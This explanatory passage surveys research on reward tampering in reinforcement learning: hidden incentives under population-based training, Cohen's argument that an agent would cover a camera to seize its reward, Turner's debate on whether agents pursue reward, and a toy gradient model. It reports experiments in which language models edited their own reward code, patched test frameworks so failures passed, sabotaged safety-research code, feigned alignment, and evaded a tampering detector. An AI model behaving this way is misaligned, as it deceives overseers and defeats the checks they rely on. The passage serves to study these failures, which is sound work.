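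*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied what happens when a second process selects among learners. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes, as when a recommender changes its users. A learner has an incentive to cause such a shift if doing so would improve performance. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden if the learner would not act on it even with unlimited capacity and training.

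In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self, so its reward depends on its current action and its action at the previous step.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current reward and takes a full point from the next one. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The researchers trained the agent on its present reward only, so a properly myopic agent should defect. In a diagram of that objective, the next state has no arrow to the utility, so the path test rules out any incentive to control that state.

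Learners given ordinary myopic training passed the test almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, the same kind of selection as in the recommender experiment. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20 per cent of learners with copies of the best 20 per cent, ranked by their reward on the last step of the interval. A learner that has been cooperating scores at least 0 on that step because of its good history, while a habitual defector scores −1/2, so selection favours cooperators. With large populations, cooperation often became the dominant behaviour, even though the researchers had not changed the reward or made any single learner less myopic.

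A longer horizon cannot explain why cooperation spread even when selection followed every step. Krueger and colleagues suspect that selection also exploits a correlation between a learner's successive choices. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, so it is now receiving the benefit of that choice. The researchers tested the two explanations separately. An outer loop that optimised solely for total reward over the interval taught cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. A myopic Q-learner with no outer loop, which could exploit only the correlation, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs.

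The Q-learner fails through the same cycle as a simple version of decoupled Q-learning. If it takes its favoured action 95 per cent of the time, cooperating averages −0.05 while it favours cooperation, and defecting averages −0.45 once it favours defection. Its old estimate for cooperation is then the higher of the two, so it goes back to favouring cooperation.

Environment swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training in most of these tests. With only 10 learners and selection at every step, up to 20 per cent of actions were still cooperative. Swapping did not work in the recommender simulation, where recommenders given population-based training became accurate sooner and changed their users more. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, population-based training increased the change in users only above about 60 per cent accuracy and reduced it below that. Weaker recommenders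 apparently could not exploit the incentive, so a test on a weak system may miss it.

An outer loop needs its own diagram, with the selection score as the utility. Farquhar and colleagues made this score path-specific in their recommender experiment.

### What the agent takes its reward to measure

A designer may write "diamonds delivered" in the utility node, but an agent that learns from a reward signal has to infer what the signal measures. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that no observation can show the agent that the signal measures what the designer intended.

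Cohen explains the thought experiment in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. The designers point a camera at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as reward. This setup removes the problem of knowing what is good, but the agent must still learn what it is supposed to increase. Asked why nobody just types the goal in words, Cohen says there is no clear way to turn a sentence into a program that selects actions accordingly.

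The agent's experience fits two hypotheses. The reward may depend on the number on the box or on the number that the camera sees.

| Situation | Box | Camera | Reward if it follows the box | Reward if it follows the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the way | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A card reading "1" covers the lens | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

Ordinary operation produces only the first row. The agent can test the second by holding up a card, and since the program does read the camera, it will receive 1. Suppose the agent expects 0.6 per step for 1,000 steps and gives the camera hypothesis a 1 per cent chance. Even if the test wasted a whole step, the agent would lose at most 0.6. The expected gain from receiving 1 instead of 0.6 on the remaining 999 steps is $0.01 \times 0.4 \times 999$, or about 4.

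The argument that this ends badly has six assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and probably acts rationally on them.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis about the box.
- Testing the hypotheses costs little under either of them.
- An agent with enough ways to act can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
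- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

Only the first four are needed for the agent to have a motive to tamper. The last two concern whether it could keep control of the signal while people tried to stop it.

Current-reward-function optimisation avoids part of the problem because engineers give the agent its reward function, so it doesn't have to guess the function from a signal. In direct learning, the designer must specify how the user's data relate to what the user wants, which amounts to building in the bias that the third assumption excludes. If the agent instead learns a model of its own reward, a diagram of the objective it pursues may contain the path through the camera even though the designer's diagram doesn't.

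Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid this problem and raise concerns about each. A myopic agent has no reason to take control of the signal if the benefit comes only later, which is also the idea behind MONA. An agent that imitates people does roughly what people would do. A quantiliser picks at random from the better plans that a trusted source might propose, instead of searching for the best possible plan. A risk-averse agent gives weight to the hypothesis under which its plan does worst, so it has less reason to cover the lens, which achieves nothing if the reward follows the box.

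Critics have mostly accepted that an advanced agent would think of the camera hypothesis, but they doubt that the agent would act on it. One compares the agent to a monk who knows that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation but declines them because they would change what he cares about. Cohen replied that if an agent revises its idea of success according to the reward it observes, and then pursues success, it is optimising reward, whatever its deeper reasons for wanting to succeed. The disagreement is therefore about whether a trained network keeps revising its aims in this way, and the argument from ambiguous evidence cannot show that it does.

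### Aims that form during training

A policy can learn a goal that matches the objective throughout training but differs from it afterwards, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The standard example is the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level, even though its reward function was correct.

Experiments on language models have since produced evidence closer to reward tampering. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then tested the models, without further training, in a setting where the models could edit the code that computed their own reward. The models did so in fewer than one in 500 of about 33,000 trials. Training the models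 to stop the earlier gaming reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

The rate is very low. But nobody had rewarded these models for editing a reward function, so the behaviour must have spread from other tasks. A certificate for the final setting would not have protected against it, because training there had not caused it.

In a November 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real coding environments they knew were exploitable. The model learned to make programs exit with a success code before the tests ran, and to patch the testing framework so that failures counted as passes. The second trick changes the program that computes the reward, so it is very close to reward function tampering.

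As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of cases. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear aligned in about half of its answers. Ordinary safety training on conversations improved its behaviour in conversations, but it continued to misbehave in longer tasks with tools. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable cut the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still cheated nearly all the time. The wider effects of the training therefore depended on how the model understood the cheating, which a causal influence diagram of the rewards does not represent.

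Even a model that games its reward may not be trying to maximize it. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini used a trick that earned less reward than honest laps, so an agent trying to maximize reward would have run the laps instead.

### Whether agents pursue reward at all

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that the usual worry about tampering starts from a mistake. He doubts that reinforcement learning normally produces reward optimisers, which he defines as agents that reliably prefer reward without the task to the task without reward. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. His essay covers methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning through a model of the world.

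Consider a robot that gets a reward when somebody presses a button after it puts litter in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations the robot was doing at the time, which were about litter, bins and how to move its arm. Suppose the robot later discovers that pressing the button causes this strengthening. Its past training has not strengthened any plan to get the button pressed. If it cares about clean floors, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would make the robot care about buttons.

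Turner argues that the textbook proofs that algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward don't show that a trained agent will pursue reward, because they depend on exploration that no real agent carries out. If the proofs applied to people, anyone who learned from reward would eventually cross the world to take the most rewarding drug. He also rejects the argument that agents will pursue reward because training selects for it. Training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward, such as clean floors for a cleaning robot, and evolution selected people for reproductive success without making it their overriding goal.

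This weakens both the argument that agents will tamper with their reward and the certificate that they have no incentive to. If trained agents do not maximise their objectives, a proof about maximisers does not describe them. Turner draws the same conclusion, and advises researchers to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximise and instead ask what kind of thinking each reward will strengthen.

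His argument also leaves room for another kind of reward tampering. The essay quotes his colleague Quintin Pope, who says that an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to prevent updates to its values that it would not endorse. The robot that cares about clean floors has the same motive as a TI-considering agent, and the designer cannot find that motive by inspecting the training objective, because the robot's aim came from its training history.

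The experiments do not all support Turner's view. In most REALab test episodes, standard agents moved the blocks that held their reward. They had stumbled on this behaviour in training, which then reinforced it. That fits Turner's account of how reward works, and he advises keeping the reward button away from an agent until it can foresee what pressing it would do, but the agents still tampered. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The clearest cases are programs that plan, like AlphaZero, which searches ahead for winning moves. Current-reward-function optimisation is a planning design, so the proof fits planning agents better than it fits a network that training has only nudged towards rewarded behaviour.

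Turner has since become less confident on one point. In 2022 he had not considered that language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. He still expects that ordinary training will not by itself turn a model into a reward optimiser, and he counts the low rate at which models edited the reward code in Denison's experiment as evidence for this. The experiment did not establish why models edited the code when they did.

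### What a cut path does to a learned policy

If reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it, removing an incentive changes which behaviour training strengthens. In the toy model, a policy that edits its reward function with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $1 + 9p$ under the standard objective, so training pushes $p$ up from any starting point, as long as the agent sometimes tries editing. With the reward function frozen, editing scores 0, the expected score is $1 - p$, and training pushes $p$ down. Neither calculation assumes that the agent is near its optimum or that it wants reward. The proof for decoupled approval works in a similar way and covers every update during training.

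Training changes the policy by an amount that depends on how often the agent already edits. If a single parameter $\theta$ controls the policy, the agent edits with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. A policy-gradient method changes $\theta$ in proportion to the slope of the expected score, which is $9p(1-p)$ under the standard objective and $-p(1-p)$ with the function frozen.

| Chance of editing $p$ | Push under the standard objective | Push with the function frozen |
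|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +2.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.01 | +0.089 | −0.0099 |

Training corrects a policy that edits the function once in a hundred attempts about 25 times more weakly than one that edits it half the time. A rare tendency to tamper from elsewhere, such as gaming on other tasks or text the model read before reinforcement learning, could therefore survive a lot of training under a certified objective. If the agent can edit the function and gather the diamond in the same step, gathering scores 1 with or without the edit, so training does not discourage editing.

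To train away the tendency to tamper, the designer has to score tampering below honest work, which requires detecting it. The REALab agent trained against a detector learned to evade the detector.
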